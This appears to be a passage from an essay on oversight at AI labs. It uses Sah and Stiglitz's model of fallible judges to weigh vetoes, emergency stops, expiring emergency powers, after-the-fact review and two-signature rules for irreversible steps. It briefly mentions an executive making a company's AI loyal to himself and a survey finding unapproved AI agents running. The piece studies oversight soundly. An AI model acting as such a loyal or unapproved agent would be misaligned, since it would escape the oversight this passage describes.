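*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in final form in 1986) assumes that everyone who judges projects sometimes accepts a bad one and sometimes rejects a good one. It compares an organization in which two judges must both approve a project with one in which either can approve it alone. If each judge approves a given project with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the first organization approves it with probability *p*² and the second with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The first accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, so rearranging the same judges can't reduce both kinds of error.

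Suppose a lab considers 100 model releases, of which 20 are unsafe. Each judge is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is safe or not.

| Who must approve | Unsafe models approved, out of 20 | Safe models blocked, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Two independent judges | 0.2 (1%) | 15.2 (19%) |
| Three independent judges | 0.02 (0.1%) | 21.7 (27.1%) |
| Two judges, the second copying the first 80% of the time | 1.6 (8.2%) | 9.4 (11.8%) |

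A second judge with a veto prevents 1.8 unsafe releases and blocks an additional 7.2 safe ones, or four safe releases for each unsafe one prevented. The veto is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than four times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. A wrong block often does fairly little harm, because the lab can test the model further and propose it again. An unsafe release could do thousands of times as much harm if it leads to a catastrophe.

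The threshold is four because there are four safe proposals for every unsafe one. If only one proposal in 20 were unsafe, the threshold would be 19. It also depends on how readily the judges approve models. People who profit from releases probably lean toward approval. If each judge approved 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, and one proposal in five were unsafe, the threshold would fall to about 0.9. The veto would then be worthwhile even if blocking a safe model were as bad as releasing an unsafe one.

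Most individual vetoes would still be mistakes. In the original example, the second judge rejects nine proposals that the first approved, and about seven of them are safe. The two opinions cancel out, so the odds that the model is safe are the same as before anyone looked at it. A chief executive could show that four out of five of his safety committee's vetoes were wrong, and the committee might still be well worth having.

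The same arithmetic supports the complaint that too many overseers paralyze a company. A third judge with a veto prevents only 0.18 more unsafe releases and blocks 6.5 more safe ones, so adding one is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is more than 36 times as harmful as a wrong block. For a fourth judge, the threshold is 324 times. A company could instead have several judges without requiring them all to agree. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah 1991) gives a formula for the best number of approvals. For a committee of five with the same error rates, a simple majority is best until an unsafe release is 36 times as harmful as a wrong block. Above that ratio the committee should require four votes, and above about 2,900 it should require all five.

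The model's main prediction has some support outside AI. *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested it on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer bad stocks and missed more good ones. But a fund learns fairly soon whether a stock was a good choice, and one bad stock rarely ruins it. Nobody has comparable data on frontier AI models, so the 10% error rate is only an illustration.

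### What capture does to the arithmetic

A captured overseer may mostly repeat the chief executive's judgment. If the overseer copies the chief executive 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance that both approve an unsafe model is 10% × (80% + 20% × 10%), or 8.2%. With an independent overseer, it would be 1%. The captured overseer also blocks fewer safe models, so the veto is still worthwhile at the same threshold of four, but its net benefit is only a fifth as large.

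A captured overseer is nearly useless by himself, but he becomes harmful if other people relax because he is there. Sah and Stiglitz find that when two judges must both approve, the best standard for each is lower than if either could approve alone, because each knows that the other will also check. That works well if both really check. But if a chief executive relies on his committee, he might approve 15% of unsafe models instead of 10%. If the committee then copies him 80% of the time, together they approve 12.3% of unsafe models, more than the 10% he would have approved without a committee.

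A second judge needs separate evidence as well as a separate salary, because even honest people who dislike each other can make the same mistakes if they read the same test results. For example, an error in a safety test could mislead both OpenAI's safety committee and Altman.

The calculation also treats each release as a new problem, although one leader's mistakes tend to resemble each other. Like the research on powerful chief executives, Sah's analysis suggests that concentrated power makes results more variable. He cites Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Idi Amin of Uganda as examples of how well or badly concentrated power can turn out. The variation matters most if a loss is so bad that a good later leader may be unable to repair the damage.

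### When failing to act is the disaster

In an emergency, the worst mistake may be to do nothing. Suppose a lab receives 100 alerts about models that are already running, and 20 of the alerts are genuine. Each judge is again wrong 10% of the time.

With one judge, the lab misses two of the 20 emergencies and orders eight needless stops. If two judges must agree to a stop, it misses 3.8 emergencies and orders 0.8 needless stops. If either can order a stop alone, it misses 0.2 emergencies and orders 15.2 needless stops. Giving a second person the power to stop a model is worthwhile if a missed emergency does more than four times as much harm as a needless stop. The case for letting several people stop the model independently is stronger when emergencies are harder to recover from.

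Genuine alerts may be much rarer than one in five. If only one in 100 is genuine, the threshold rises to 99. A break-in at another company could easily be more than 99 times as bad as interrupting an internal test, but the rule might do more harm than good for a model that hospitals use all day.

Letting either person order a stop also saves time, because the lab waits only for whoever answers the phone first.

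### One may stop, several must agree to proceed

These two results lead to an asymmetric rule. Any one of several authorized people may take a protective action, but an expansive action needs the agreement of more than one of them. A chief executive can still shut down a model alone at any hour, but needs another authorized person's agreement to restart it, because restarting is an expansive action.

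The two halves of the rule are consistent. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring everyone to accept a project gives the same result as letting anyone veto it. If a model may run only while all the authorized people consent, any of them can stop it. They also point out that whoever vetoes a project has to tell everyone who might otherwise go ahead with it. A stop at a lab could fail if another team doesn't hear about it and restarts the model.

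#### Needless stops

The rule works badly if too many people can stop a model. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless alert for a real danger, the chance that at least one orders a stop is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Engineers would soon look for ways around the stops. People might also misuse the power. A director might threaten to stop a training run unless he gets his way on another matter, or an employee might stop a launch to embarrass a colleague.

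Punishing people for needless stops would discourage honest ones too. Quick review is a better remedy, because a two-hour stop gives less leverage than a two-month one. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since a high count may mean alert supervision or poor work beforehand. They think counting the decisions that changed after somebody objected is more useful.

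#### Actions that are both protective and expansive

Some actions reduce one danger while increasing another. Giving Mythos to software companies helped them find flaws, but it also gave more people access to a powerful hacking tool. Similarly, publicly disclosing the cryptography findings may speed up the move to new methods, but it may also help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so organizations can't simply patch them.

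A lab could also describe almost any expansion as protection against a worse competitor, as Musk's fear of DeepMind illustrates. The rule would restrain nobody if good intentions were enough to make an action protective. Classifying an action by its immediate effect on capability, access or power is safer. An action that both protects and expands would then need a second approval, ideally from someone who has agreed to answer within a few hours.

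Revoking an overseer's access is not protective, even though revoking access usually looks that way. Kastner's chief executive could lock out the auditors, call it a security measure and give himself more freedom to tamper with the models. An emergency power to cut off access should therefore not apply to the people who review its use, or to the records they need.

The rule can also do harm if stopping is dangerous. A hospital may depend on a model to check prescriptions, or a software company may be using one to fight off an attack. A lab that can switch to an older model can stop much more safely than one that can only turn everything off.

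### Powers that expire

In some emergencies, a chief executive may need to do something other than simply stop, such as share a dangerous model with the government overnight or give one engineer unusual access. If this authority expires, the executive can act first but needs other people's consent to continue.

An emergency power's expiry date matters less than who can renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. An emergency power at a lab would probably last just as long if the chief executive could renew it alone.

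Requiring other people to renew a power doesn't help much either if they know too little about how it is used, as the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act show. Congress passed the act in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, and set many of its powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of them permanent but kept an expiry date on section 215, which let the government obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 the government relied on this section for the bulk collection of phone records that Senator Wyden tried to warn about. Congress renewed section 215 several more times, even though many members knew little about how the government was using it.

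By the next deadline, in June 2015, the public knew about the program, and its supporters could no longer keep it by preventing a vote. Section 215 lapsed for a day, and Congress restored it without the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics leverage, but they could use it only because by then they knew what they were voting on. Directors who vote on renewing a chief executive's emergency power would likewise need someone other than him to give them a record of how he had used it.

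Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor who could impose a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend. The lab would have the right to a fast appeal. These rules limit the supervisor's power, but letting the stop expire conflicts with the asymmetric rule, because the model could restart by default if the body fails to act in time. A default restart may be reasonable for a product that many customers need. For an internal test, the stop could stay in force until the body decides, since a delay would do little harm.

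They also suggest that AI agents expire on a set date unless someone renews them. Each agent would have a named owner, a written purpose and only the permissions it needs. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had found unapproved agents running, but advise treating the figure as rough because the survey was done for a company that sells control tools.

### Review after the fact

A chief executive could also act alone and have the decision reviewed afterward. This doesn't delay the decision, and it works best if the action is reversible and the reviewers can impose a penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how he made the decision, not how it turned out. The reviewers would check whether he disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. If they judged only the outcome, leaders may avoid any hard decision that could end badly, like a surgeon who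 improves his record by refusing the sickest patients.

Later review offers little protection against an action that puts the decision-maker beyond the reviewers' power. If Kastner's chief executive succeeds in making the company's AI loyal to himself, the committee that investigates him will be relying on that AI. Reviewers also cannot retrieve a model file once it has been published, so both kinds of action need a second opinion beforehand.

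Reviewers also need to explain why they did not act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had been worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to intervene so that someone else can review them.

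### A second signature for irreversible steps

The US Air Force requires two people for certain actions involving nuclear weapons. In the best-known version, two officers turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same principle for irreversible decisions about AI. They propose a supervisor who would work inside the lab with an employee's access and could halt three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. All participating labs would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, so no lab could dismiss a supervisor it found inconvenient.

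Requiring a second signature slows a decision only if nobody is available to sign. Suppose one authorized person answers within an hour 90% of the time. Adding two equally reliable, independently available deputies raises the chance of an answer within an hour to 99.9%. The lab has to brief all three in advance, which again makes secrets slightly harder to keep.

Lawyers also need to word the requirement carefully. *AI Governance*, an article by the venture capital fund Variant, describes how the advertising company The Trade Desk moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada by a simple majority vote. Its charter required two-thirds for certain changes but didn't mention such a move, so a court allowed it. A rule requiring two signatures for a "release" might similarly fail to cover internal deployment or handing a model to a partner. Variant recommends a short list of specific actions that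 the overseer can block, and notes that investors accept this more readily than an open-ended veto. A fund that invests in startups has its own reasons to prefer narrow vetoes, but a precise list also makes it easier for a court to decide whether the company broke the rule.

The person who signs must also be hard to remove. Google promised DeepMind's founders an independent ethics board, but according to Variant, Google replaced it after one meeting.

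### Triggers fixed in advance

A lab can also decide before an emergency what will stop a test or delay a release, as OpenAI did with its rule for serious alerts, so that nobody has to win that argument during one. But somebody still has to choose the trigger and judge whether the lab has reached it. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it." Karnofsky's account of the old Anthropic policy shows how much pressure this can put on the people who do the measuring.

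A trigger based on time is harder to dispute than one based on danger. Anyone with access to the records can check whether 14 days have passed, but experts may disagree for months about whether a model could help build a biological weapon. But a fixed wait is the same for harmless and dangerous models, and it may end before the evaluators have learned anything useful.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each lab publish how long every new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team with full access needed to check it. If models take four months to build and six to check, each new generation adds to a backlog of unanswered questions, which they call "review debt". They don't claim that checking must be faster than building. The lab would state in advance what the reviewers must finish before its next major step, and someone outside the lab would eventually verify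 that they had finished. A lab could still cheat by starting the clock late or making the review trivial, so the supervisor would keep the original logs.

A lab could publish these measures, and the names of the people who hold each power, without waiting for its competitors. Binding stops would come later, through a contract that would take effect only once a set number of labs had signed. This condition protects the first lab to sign from having to slow down alone, but gives the others a reason to wait. A lab could still withdraw when a stop threatened years of work, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues think the arrangement would eventually need a law.

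The paper supports its proposals with 50 older examples, from Roman vetoes to factory stop cords, but acknowledges that these are illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have an interest in labs adopting such reviews. A lab could test part of the proposal cheaply by staging a false emergency at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, then measuring how long the person on duty takes to stop the model and checking whether anyone can restart it alone.
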